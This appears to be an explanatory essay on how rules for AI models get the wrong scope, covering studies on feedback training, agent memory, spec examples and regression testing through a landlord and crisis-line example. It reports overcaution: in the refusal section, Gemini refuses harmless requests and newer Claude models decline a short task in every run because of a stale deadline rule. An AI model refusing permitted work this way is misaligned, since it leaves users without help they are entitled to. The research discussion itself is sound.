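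When an existing rule is the problem, adding a new rule instead of editing the old one leaves the problem in place. Rule A, for example, would leave the rule about emotional topics unchanged, and so would every further exception.

### The fork in the microwave

Developers can also have a model write the rules, but choosing the right scope is hard for models too. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) introduces a system that responds when an AI agent causes harm. After each relevant action, the system checks for an incident using plain-language rules. If it finds one, it has the agent limit the damage and then write a new rule to block similar plans in future.

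In the main tests, people wrote the rules for detecting incidents. Xiao and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to write them, giving it three human-written rules and some examples of risky tasks. Some of its rules were too specific and others too abstract. For a household robot, one rule covered only the action "put metal fork in microwave", so it would miss other dangerous objects. Another rule, that a microwave may cause a fire hazard, does not identify the dangerous action and could raise an alarm when the microwave is being used safely to heat food.

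A good rule here would probably mention metal, since that is what makes the fork dangerous. The model needed to keep only that detail from the example. The specific rule kept other details too, and the abstract rule left out even the metal.

GPT-5's rules still worked fairly well. They detected 96 per cent of household incidents, while the human-written rules detected all of them. The gap was larger for coding agents, where GPT-5's rules detected about 85 per cent of incidents and the human-written rules 96 per cent.

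The human-written rules also raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. Some of these closely resembled dangerous tasks, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork. But in 27 of the 35 browser tasks the agent failed for unrelated reasons, so those runs were a weaker test. Because the test used the human-written rules, it doesn't show how often GPT-5's abstract rules would have stopped a harmless task.

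In Xiao and colleagues' tests, as in the retests by Deng and colleagues, a new rule that the agent wrote after an incident could pass even if it covered only that incident.

### Feedback that spreads too far

In one of the best-known examples of an overly broad rule, Google's Gemini model drew ethnically varied groups of people in historical scenes where this was plainly wrong. Google explained after the February 2024 incident that it had tuned the model to show a range of people, and had failed to account for cases where it shouldn't. The tuning made sense for requests such as a picture of football players, where the user may well want variety, but not for requests for people from a particular time and place.

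In the same month, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) described the problem on a smaller scale in *RLVF*. Suppose a user says, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The feedback states when it applies, but a model that simply has this sentence in its instructions may stop using emojis elsewhere too. Among the existing methods they tested, those that made a model follow feedback better where it applied generally also changed its behaviour more where it didn't.

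Their method, called C3PO, trains the model to follow the feedback and also to leave everything else alone:

1. GPT-4 reads the feedback and lists categories of request in which it might matter.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes some requests to which the feedback applies and some that merely look similar. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection.
3. The model that is going to be trained answers all of these requests as it normally would.
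4. Where the feedback applies, the model revises its own answer to follow it.
5. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers where the feedback applies, and to reproduce its original answers everywhere else.

In one example, the user wants only code in reply to specific questions about Python. The feedback applies to a request for a simple Python program. A question about good C++ libraries looks similar but should get a normal answer, as should an unrelated question about the Haitian revolution.

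The quantity that training tries to make small, known as the loss, has three parts:

total loss = loss on requests where the feedback applies + λ₁ × loss on unrelated requests + λ₂ × loss on similar-looking requests

The first part is large when the model fails to prefer the revised answers. The other two are large when it drifts from its old answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much that drift matters. If both were zero, nothing in the training would discourage the model from dropping emojis everywhere.

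With C3PO, the model followed the feedback about as well as it did when the feedback was in its instructions, but overgeneralised 30 per cent less. On a score combining both goals, C3PO beat earlier methods by more than 10 per cent.

In the landlord case, the requests that only look similar would matter most. They should include the one from the suicidal tenant who wants a note, because rules B and C disagree about it. C3PO can teach a model to respect a boundary, but someone has to choose that boundary first. Since GPT-4 would write the requests, it would have to decide where the tenant's complaint stops applying. This is easy when the complaint is about using emojis with a boss, but much harder when it is as ambiguous as the tenant's.

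### Lessons that lose their conditions

A rule can start with the right scope and lose it when someone rewrites it. This can happen repeatedly in more recent agents, which often keep written lessons and revise them after each task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one pattern of coloured squares into another.

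One experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could always solve without lessons. The model then wrote lessons from these puzzles and repeatedly revised them, using the correct solutions. After ten rounds of revising the lessons one puzzle at a time, it solved only about 53 per cent of the puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it solved every one, even after 50 rounds. The model had the same correct solutions both times, so the drop came from how it revised its lessons.

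A larger test gave less dramatic results. On 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4's average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5 per cent without lessons, 55.1 per cent after one round and 38.5 per cent after ten. The drop after one round could be chance, but the drop after ten rounds is too large for that.

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The model grouped tasks that only looked alike. When it turned experiences into general lessons, it sometimes left out when those lessons applied, so they interfered with other tasks. When it saw too many similar examples, its lessons fitted those examples but worked poorly on new ones. Rewriting can therefore make a lesson too broad or too narrow, depending partly on what the model has just seen.

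Stronger models had the same problem, but later. When four newer models managed their own lessons over 400 steps, all four improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without lessons, peaked at 80 and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 per cent to 58 and then fell to 48, still above its score without lessons.

Agents that could keep the original puzzles and solutions were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn every experience into a lesson. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents can't keep the originals indefinitely, because the records keep growing.

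Their study and Chakrabarti's both describe people or models editing a rule without the information that explains it, although the results seem to conflict because one study warns against merging lessons and the other against letting them pile up. The missing information is a reason to record the failure behind every rule, not only behind temporary ones. An editor who wants to shorten "Suggest professional help only where there are signs of risk" could then see why it includes the condition about risk.

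### When a model refuses a harmless request

In its account of Gemini's historical pictures, Google also said that the model had become far more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests. Some programmers report similar problems with their own rules. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 18 of the 99 developers said that the AI often ignored their rules or that the rules had bad side effects, such as restricting it too much. The survey put both complaints in one category, so it doesn't show how many developers found the AI too restricted.

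Cai and colleagues also found that people seldom change their rules about security, but 62 per cent of the changes they make are deletions. They suggest that vague, strict instructions such as "write secure code" make models overly defensive, and that developers then remove these instructions and rely on other tools. This is plausible, but a count of deletions can't show why people made them.

The replays in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study provide an accidental measurement. One of the instruction files told agents to stop and ask before doing non-essential work on the tools if a deadline was close. The replays used old copies of the files on a computer whose clock showed the current date, which made past deadlines look imminent. The rule had a sensible reason, but it didn't hold in the replays. When asked to do a short task and estimate how long it would take, the models responded as follows:

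| Model | Runs in which it declined the task |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 of 6 |

The oldest Claude model did the task every time, and the two newer ones never did. The sample is tiny and the set-up was faulty, so we can't use this result to estimate how often these models refuse ordinary users. But it fits OpenAI's warning about old rules and GPT-6 Astra, which follows written instructions more closely than earlier models did.

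### Four faults and their repairs

A bad reply doesn't show whether the rule applied too widely or required too much. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separates these faults. Its system, GUIDE, teaches an AI to facilitate text chats among three people on tasks such as discussing a policy, dividing some money or choosing a charity.

The facilitator follows a written playbook and names the rules behind each decision to speak or stay silent. Another model judges samples of those decisions. A reviewing model then sorts the bad decisions into four categories, which also apply to the landlord case.

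| Fault | Meaning | Example with a crisis line | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfire | A sound rule applied where it shouldn't | The rule about professional help applies to a tenant who is only sad | Add a condition that switches the rule off there |
| Overreach | The rule applied, but the action was too strong, too early or too frequent | A user is at some risk, and the model writes three paragraphs about therapy before the note | Keep the condition and ask for less |
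| Conflict | Two rules pulled in opposite directions and the wrong one won | "Keep to the requested length" beats "help people in danger" | State which rule takes priority |
| Gap | No rule covered the situation | A user says that a friend is in danger, and the rules mention only users | Write a new rule based on something the model can observe |

The instructions for the reviewing model give repairs for misfire, conflict and gap, but not for overreach. The repair for overreach in the table follows from the definition of overreach.

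A rule misfires when it applies in too many situations, and overreaches when it demands too much. If a reviewer mistakes overreach for a misfire, they will add an exception, and some users who needed a brief mention of support will get nothing. When two rules conflict, each may have a sensible scope by itself, so narrowing either could create a new problem.

Liu and colleagues also tried to stop the reviewer from overreacting. It must see the same pattern in at least two decisions before it draws a lesson. It must also examine decisions that went well, because reviewing only failures would make the playbook too restrictive.

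GUIDE also does not treat every rule that the facilitator named as a cause when a decision went badly. In one comparison of 38 cases, that approach would have attributed the fault to rules in 27, whereas a model that checked whether each rule had caused the fault attributed it to rules in only five. A developer who blames every rule involved in a failure could easily weaken rules that were working.

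### What conditions gained and lost

GUIDE's final playbook had 53 rules. Liu and colleagues compared it with experts' separate instructions for each kind of chat, which contained 97 distinct points. Ten of those points appeared in the playbook in full, and another 37 in part. Much of the improvement came from stating more exactly when to do something. For example, the experts had told the facilitator not to disrupt a productive conversation. Under the playbook, it had to stay silent during rapid exchanges and wait when one participant had just asked another a question.

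The judging model preferred the playbook's decisions 61 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. In live chats with new participants, the facilitator spoke about a quarter less often, and people reported slightly less friction. The chats with the experts' instructions came from a separate study, so differences between the two groups of participants may explain part of the result.

The playbook also lost some useful unconditional rules. For example, groups dividing a sum of money could use only whole dollars. The experts' instructions included this constraint, but the playbook omitted it. The number of agreed deals whose shares fell short of the total rose from 3 of 130 to 12 of 138. Because Liu and colleagues tested several outcomes, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it shows a risk of preferring conditional rules everywhere. A reminder about whole dollars takes only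 a few words, and groups that don't need it can ignore it.

### Which error people notice

People may notice a rule that is too broad more easily than one that is too narrow, or the reverse, depending on whether the rule requires an action or forbids it. The tenant complained about a broad rule because it led to an unwanted hotline, and a missing hotline is less likely to prompt a complaint.

| | Too narrow | Too broad |
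|---|---|---|
| Rule that requires a crisis line | Someone in danger gets no number, which is hard to notice | Someone who is only sad gets a number, which is easy to notice |
| Rule that forbids a crisis line | Someone who is only sad gets a number, which is easy to notice | Someone in danger gets no number, which is hard to notice |

People generally notice something unwanted more readily than something missing. The ledger of agent failures fits this pattern. Stale text means an update is missing, and 35 of the 48 recorded cases were found on the day Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran two full audits. Without those 35 cases, stale text would have been 13 of 83 failures instead of 48 of 118.

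Rules with visible effects are an exception. The command filter stopped a harmless edit, which could not go ahead until someone dealt with the block. A user whose request the model refuses also knows that something is missing. But if the model leaves a sentence out of an otherwise good reply, the user has nothing to compare the reply with.

If the people who maintain the rules delete one that was still needed, a particular failure may come back, and a colleague can point to the deletion. Keeping a rule that is no longer needed may make every reply slightly worse, but nobody can trace the damage to that rule. Chakrabarti uses this difference to help explain why people add instructions more readily than they remove them.

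In the earlier comparison, missing someone in danger could easily outweigh hundreds of unwanted suggestions, but the unwanted suggestions are easier to notice because they produce complaints. If the staff judge their new rule by whether complaints about hotlines stop, rule B will look as good as rule C for anyone who asks for a piece of writing, including the suicidal tenant.

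## Using further cases to decide between rules

The staff can compare rules B and C before they get a complaint from a suicidal tenant. They can write such a tenant's message themselves and decide how the model should answer it. If they want the answer to include a crisis line, they have to reject rule B.

To choose between the remaining rules, the staff need discriminating cases, meaning situations on which at least two of those rules give different verdicts, like the two in the earlier table. A message from another crying user whose cat has died and who wants two lines for a landlord would eliminate none of Rules A to D, because they all forbid the hotline there too. Five hundred such messages would show that the fault is common, but they wouldn't help determine its scope.

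### Changing one feature at a time

The tenant's message had five features: a dead pet, crying, a request for writing, a set length and no sign of risk. The staff can write five test messages, each of which changes only one feature. For each message, they decide whether the model should leave out the crisis line.

Each answer halves the list of 32 conditions. For example, 16 of them require a dead pet and 16 don't. If the model should also leave out the hotline when a grandmother has died, the 16 that require a pet are wrong, but if a hotline is acceptable in that case, the other 16 are wrong. The remaining features can be tested in the same way. The staff might answer as follows.

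| Change to the tenant's message | Leave out the crisis line? | Rules eliminated | Conditions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grandmother has died, not a dog | Yes | A | 16 |
| The tenant doesn't mention crying | Yes | None | 8 |
| The tenant wants a two-line answer about late rent, not a note | Yes | A and B | 4 |
| The tenant sets no length for the note | Yes | None | 2 |
| The tenant shows signs of suicidal thinking | No | A, B and D | 1 |

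After the first four answers, two conditions remain. One requires nothing, as in rule D, and the other requires only that there is no sign of risk, as in rule C. The last message rules out rule D, which leaves rule C.

Rule E is consistent with any set of answers, because whoever applies it can say that the person needed whatever the staff decided. This is a weakness, because the model can't use such a rule to work out what to do with the next message.

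### Why it takes five answers

A series of *n* yes/no answers has 2ⁿ possible outcomes. Four answers can sort 32 conditions into at most 16 groups, so some conditions would still share a group. Five answers are the fewest that can guarantee only one condition remains.

The staff might need fewer tests if they are lucky. Suppose they try a message from someone who is having a dull Sunday and wants to chat, which shares only the absence of risk with the tenant's message. If a hotline is out of place there, the test rules out 30 of the 32 conditions, but if it is acceptable, the test rules out only two. Someone who thought all 32 equally likely would expect to rule out fewer than four, whereas changing one feature always rules out 16. But staff who are already fairly sure that pets, tears and notes don't matter could sensibly try the dull Sunday first.

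The figure of five also depends on the right rule being on the list. Perhaps the model should leave out crisis lines unless there are signs of risk or the user asks for one. None of the 32 conditions mentions asking, so the same five answers would still lead to rule C, and the staff would have no sign that the right rule was missing. They could avoid this by putting every grouping of the 32 situations on the list. But then 2³¹ rules would fit the complaint, and to choose one, the staff would have to decide each of the 31 remaining situations by hand.

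The answers must also be reliable. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, all five are right only 59 per cent of the time. Having three reviewers answer each question and taking the majority answer raises this to 87 per cent. That figure assumes the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which may not be true if they have all just read the tenant's complaint.

Finally, further cases can help only if the rules treat some of them differently. A message can't set the length of a piece of writing without asking for writing, so the third test message asks for a two-line answer instead. If even that were impossible, a condition requiring a set length would cover exactly the same messages as one requiring both writing and a set length, and the staff wouldn't need to choose between them. It is a more serious problem when the rules do differ but nobody can find out what the user wanted.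 *TellOnce* (2026) describes a cautious approach, in which a system that learns from programmers' corrections stores no lasting rule if it can't reliably determine a correction's scope.

### Near misses

Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, built a program around a similar idea in 1970. It learned concepts such as "arch" from arrangements of toy blocks that a teacher chose. The teacher first presented an arch, with two upright blocks supporting a third, and then a near miss, an arrangement that just fails to be an arch. In one near miss, the two uprights touched. Since this was the only important difference, the program could infer that an arch needs a gap between its uprights. A random heap of blocks isn't an arch, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program couldn't have identified which differences mattered.

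For a rule about leaving out crisis lines, the message from the suicidal tenant is a near miss. The message about the grandmother isn't, because the verdict stays the same, but it helps show which details the rule can ignore. Winston's teacher similarly also presented arches with a wedge on top, and the program learned from them that the shape of the top block didn't matter.

Real conversations rarely come in pairs that differ in only one way. Someone who writes about wanting to die will probably also write differently about the rent, so a reviewer who compares two real messages may think the wrong difference matters. Staff will usually have to create the second message by editing the first.

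### Examples in OpenAI's spec

A published spec can use examples in the same way. OpenAI includes relatively few examples in its spec and chooses the most informative ones. These examples usually pair a compliant reply with a non-compliant one, often for a hard request near a decision boundary. OpenAI wants an example to show a difficult conflict and take a clear position on it, without other distracting ambiguities.

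In Winston's pairs, the teacher changed the arrangement of blocks, while OpenAI's pairs usually keep the request fixed and change the reply. Such a pair explains well what the model should do, but it doesn't establish where the rule stops applying. In the tobacco example, the model writes a business plan without a lecture, which leaves open whether it should also write a plan to sell cigarettes outside schools.

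OpenAI uses its Model Spec Evals to cover as many of the spec's statements as it can with a small number of representative scenarios, partly to check that models interpret the text as OpenAI intended. Such scenarios are good for finding a rule that the model ignores altogether, but less useful for finding a misplaced boundary, because two readings of a rule usually give the same result in a typical case.

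### Are the new examples too easy?

thezvi has a sharper criticism of the spec that OpenAI revised in October 2026. Many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations all lead to the same verdict, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. In the language of the landlord case, they aren't discriminating cases.

The objection is fairly strong against the example of the committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision. Rules about honesty, objectivity and respect for the user's judgment would all exclude a slanted reply. As thezvi points out, saying that you are a Democrat isn't a request for biased coverage.

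The example does rule out one reading. The revised spec also tells the model to use what it knows about a user, and a model could take this to include the user's politics. Few people would defend that reading, but a model trained to please might well learn it. Changing one feature would make the example harder. The user might have said in a conversation last month, "When I ask about politics, give me the progressive case." Sensible readers could disagree about whether that explicit request still counts.

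The objection works less well against an example about food. A user asks the model to find a nearby restaurant and order chicken pad Thai for under $20. The model can see an old order confirmation in which the user told a different restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants it to ask whether to add a note about the allergy before it places the order. There are two bad replies:

- The model places the order and ignores the allergy.
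- The model adds the note without asking, and so passes on information that the user gave to someone else.

Unlike the first bad reply, the second isn't an easy case, because many thoughtful people would add the note and think they were being careful. The example therefore settles something a reader couldn't have guessed. thezvi agrees with the example's broader point but complains that the example is odd, since pad Thai normally comes with peanuts.

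That oddness makes the example harder to learn from. The reason to ask might be that the allergy is severe, that the dish usually contains the allergen, or that the model learned of the allergy from an email. OpenAI's title for the example refers to a "tool-derived fact", which suggests that the reason is the email. A second example would confirm this if it showed that the model should add the note without asking when the user had mentioned the allergy directly.

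The revised spec contains at least one such pair, about the user who asked for help resisting sweets. The model checks before ordering a cake unless the user acknowledges the earlier instruction. The two cases differ only in that acknowledgement, so a reader can tell that it is why the model acts differently.

An easy example can still be worth including if models get it wrong, because it corrects a known fault. But it shouldn't replace a hard one. A writer can check whether an example is hard by trying to name a plausible rule that it eliminates.

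### Searching for cases with twelve models

Writing hard cases by hand is slow, and writers tend to think of the conflicts they already know about. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, automated the search:

1. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
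2. For each pair, a model wrote a request that forces a choice between the two values, then rewrote it in two versions that each lean towards one of them. After filtering, this gave more than 410,000 scenarios.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them.
4. Claude 4 Opus scored how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly for).
5. The disagreement on a scenario was the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure.

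A standard deviation of 1.5 or more in the scores counted as high. This would happen if, for instance, six models strongly favoured a value and six were neutral. More than 70,000 of the 300,000 varied scenarios produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

The method resembles query by committee, a machine learning technique that trains several models on the same examples, then selects the new example on which they disagree most for labelling. OpenAI's models can reasonably serve as the committee because OpenAI trains them all to follow one spec. If their responses to a request conflict, the spec may allow more than one reading.

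To test this, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 judge whether replies from five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, complied with OpenAI's spec. A reply failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | At least one of the five replies fails | All five replies fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
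| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If five replies go in different directions, a clear spec should rule out some of them, so some violations aren't surprising. It is better evidence of a fault in the spec when the replies vary widely and all of them violate it, because the spec may allow no reply at all. Zhang and colleagues found examples in which the rule to assume good intentions required the model to help and a safety rule required it to refuse.

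Disagreement between models didn't reveal every problem. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this broke the spec, which said that no topic was off limits and that the model should present views from across the spectrum of opinion. They compare the essay to the tobacco business plan. Someone defending the refusal could answer that the essay would contain false claims, while a business plan needn't. The tobacco example fits both readings of the spec, so we can't use it to choose between them.

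In another scenario, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed all the replies, so their verdicts didn't separate the more helpful ones from the rest. Rule C has the same limitation, because a warm reply to the tenant and a curt one would both comply with it.

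The judges often disagreed. Any two of them gave the same verdict between 68 and 77 per cent of the time, and their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the reply because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate.

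The scenarios deliberately force conflicts, so these percentages don't indicate how often a spec fails in ordinary use. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and differences in their size or training could also have made them disagree. The study is most useful for producing a shortlist for people to read.

### Writing cases to separate two rules

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give GPT-5 two policies on the same subject and ask it for situations that comply with one and violate the other. People, or models playing people with different backgrounds, then judge whether each policy permits each situation and, separately, whether it prohibits it.

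If *x* is the average verdict, from 0 for "prohibited" to 1 for "permitted", the disagreement on a case is:

4*x*(1 − *x*)

A case's ambiguity score is 0 if everyone agrees on whether the policy permits it, 0.36 if nine out of ten people say "permitted" and the tenth says "prohibited", and 1 if they split evenly. An answer that the policy neither permits nor prohibits the case counts as 0.5, so the score is also high when nobody can tell what the policy means. The policy's ambiguity is the average score over all the cases.

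The staff could give GPT-5 rules B and C and ask for messages that the two rules would handle differently. They could also score each rule by how much people disagree about what it requires. Rule E would probably score high, and rule D would score low because everyone can see what it forbids. A low score doesn't mean that people approve of the rule. They may all agree that rule D withholds a crisis line from the suicidal tenant and be appalled that it does.

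The method is still new. Dong and colleagues found that scores from simulated people correlated substantially with scores from real people, but they checked this on only one topic, university speech policies. They also cite a study by Clifford and others in which different models applying the same written constitution agreed only 73 per cent of the time.

### Checking what already worked

Cases where the candidate rules give different results help the staff choose between them, but the chosen rule may still spoil replies that were fine before. Programmers guard against this with regression tests, stored cases that they rerun after every change. Besides checking that a fault is gone, as replays of past failures do, regression tests check that good behaviour remains.

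*AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a system that repairs AI agents by changing their prompts, their tools and the code around them. Its prompt changes fixed 59 per cent of the failing scenarios but broke 14 per cent of the passing ones. Overly broad prompt rules were among the changes that could affect unrelated scenarios.

Whether such a change helps overall depends on how many scenarios the agent already passes. At those rates, if the agent passes 50 of 100 scenarios, a change fixes about 30 and breaks seven. If it passes 90, the change fixes about six and breaks nearly 13. Above a pass rate of about 81 per cent, a change breaks more scenarios than it fixes. Some of the 14 per cent of passing scenarios that break may fail by chance, because an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time even if nothing has changed.

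Rewriting everything at once can also damage the parts that already work. *SpecForge* (2026) follows ACE, the method that keeps its lessons in view throughout, as it repeatedly rewrites descriptions of software. One rewrite changed all the descriptions, including those that already worked, and the score fell from 0.670 to 0.604. ACE then correctly recorded that the descriptions left out important details, but recovery still took most of the next two rounds.

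*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests lessons that an agent writes after a single task on three groups of cases: similar tasks, tasks near the boundary of where the lesson applies, and tasks the agent had already handled. Many lessons helped on similar tasks but did harm on boundary tasks. Broad, vague lessons did substantially more harm than specific ones on both boundary and earlier tasks. Narrowing some of the harmful lessons reduced the harm and kept the benefit, so a rule that fails a regression test can sometimes be narrowed instead of abandoned.

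An overall pass rate can hide the cases that matter most. *ESCROW* (2026) therefore accepts a change only if, in every category of test:

pass rate after the change ≥ (1 − ε) × pass rate before it

Here ε is the proportional loss the developer will tolerate. If no candidate meets the condition, the developer keeps the old version. The table applies this condition to 1,000 invented test messages, 950 from users who are sad but safe and 50 from users at risk. It uses the error rates from the earlier comparison.

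| Rule | Safe users: correct replies | Users at risk: correct replies | Overall | Accepted if ε is 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule on emotional topics | 0 of 950 | 50 of 50 | 5% | Already in use |
| Rule D | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% | No |
| Rule C | 855 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 90% | No |
| Rule C, with weak hints treated as signs of risk | 665 of 950 | 49.5 of 50 | 71% | Yes |

Rule D has the best overall score but is the worst choice for users at risk. Only the generous version of rule C passes the test, although it has the lowest overall score of the three new rules. The ordinary version would also pass if ε were 0.1, so whoever sets ε decides how many users at risk the developer may fail.

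A model's replies vary, so one successful run proves little. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) counts a test as passed only if the model succeeds on every one of several attempts. A model that succeeds on 95 per cent of attempts would pass a ten-attempt test only about 60 per cent of the time. *CASPER* (2026) favours judging groups of closely related cases, because a single failure may be noise and an average over all the tests may hide a real decline.

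*Agentic Behavior Engineering* also recommends turning each failure into a permanent test and retiring old tests only after a review. The review matters in the landlord case because the earlier rule probably came with a test requiring the AI to mention professional help to every sad user. Rule C would fail that test, which contains the same mistake as the old rule. The staff should correct the test, but they should have to explain why. Otherwise they could get any rule to pass by deleting the tests it fails.

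People don't always test this carefully without prompting. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) studied chatbots built by educators. Most of the educators tested their chatbots, but only 23 per cent ever revised a chatbot's instructions after testing it and then tested it again. The study couldn't establish whether those who did had fewer failures. It still makes sense to keep the original message, the bad reply, the change and the new reply together, as the study recommends.

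### When reviewers disagree about the new cases

All of this assumes the staff can agree on what the model should do in each case, but they may not. One reviewer might think that a tenant who can't stop crying should hear about a crisis line, and another might find the suggestion insulting.

Some of these disagreements will disappear. The reviewers may have imagined different tenants, in which case a more detailed message will help, or they may have read the rule differently, in which case they can reword it. OpenAI reports that its staff often reach real consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete.

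Other disagreements are about values. Suppose both reviewers understand the rule in the same way and think that one in 100 people who write a certain message is in danger. The first believes that missing one person in danger is as bad as making 500 unwanted suggestions, and so wants the model to mention support. The second puts the figure at 50, and so wants the model to stay silent.

The staff could measure this difference by showing both reviewers a further series of messages, ranging from those that almost certainly come from someone in danger to those that almost certainly don't, and noting where each reviewer stops wanting a crisis line. If the reviewers' choices match their values, the first will stop when the chance of danger falls to about one in 500, and the second at about one in 50. The staff would then know which messages the reviewers disagree about, but another hundred messages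 between those two points wouldn't show which reviewer is right.

If the reviewers adopted rule E because both could sign it, the model would still have to treat the disputed messages one way or the other, and nobody would have decided which. Vague wording may not even win much support. In two large public discussions, Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements didn't attract broader agreement.

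The developer therefore has to choose a threshold, and can consult users and mental-health experts first. It can also let users ask for more or fewer suggestions, although someone in danger might turn them off. If it publishes a few of the disputed messages with the replies it wants, people who would have chosen a different threshold can at least see where it is.
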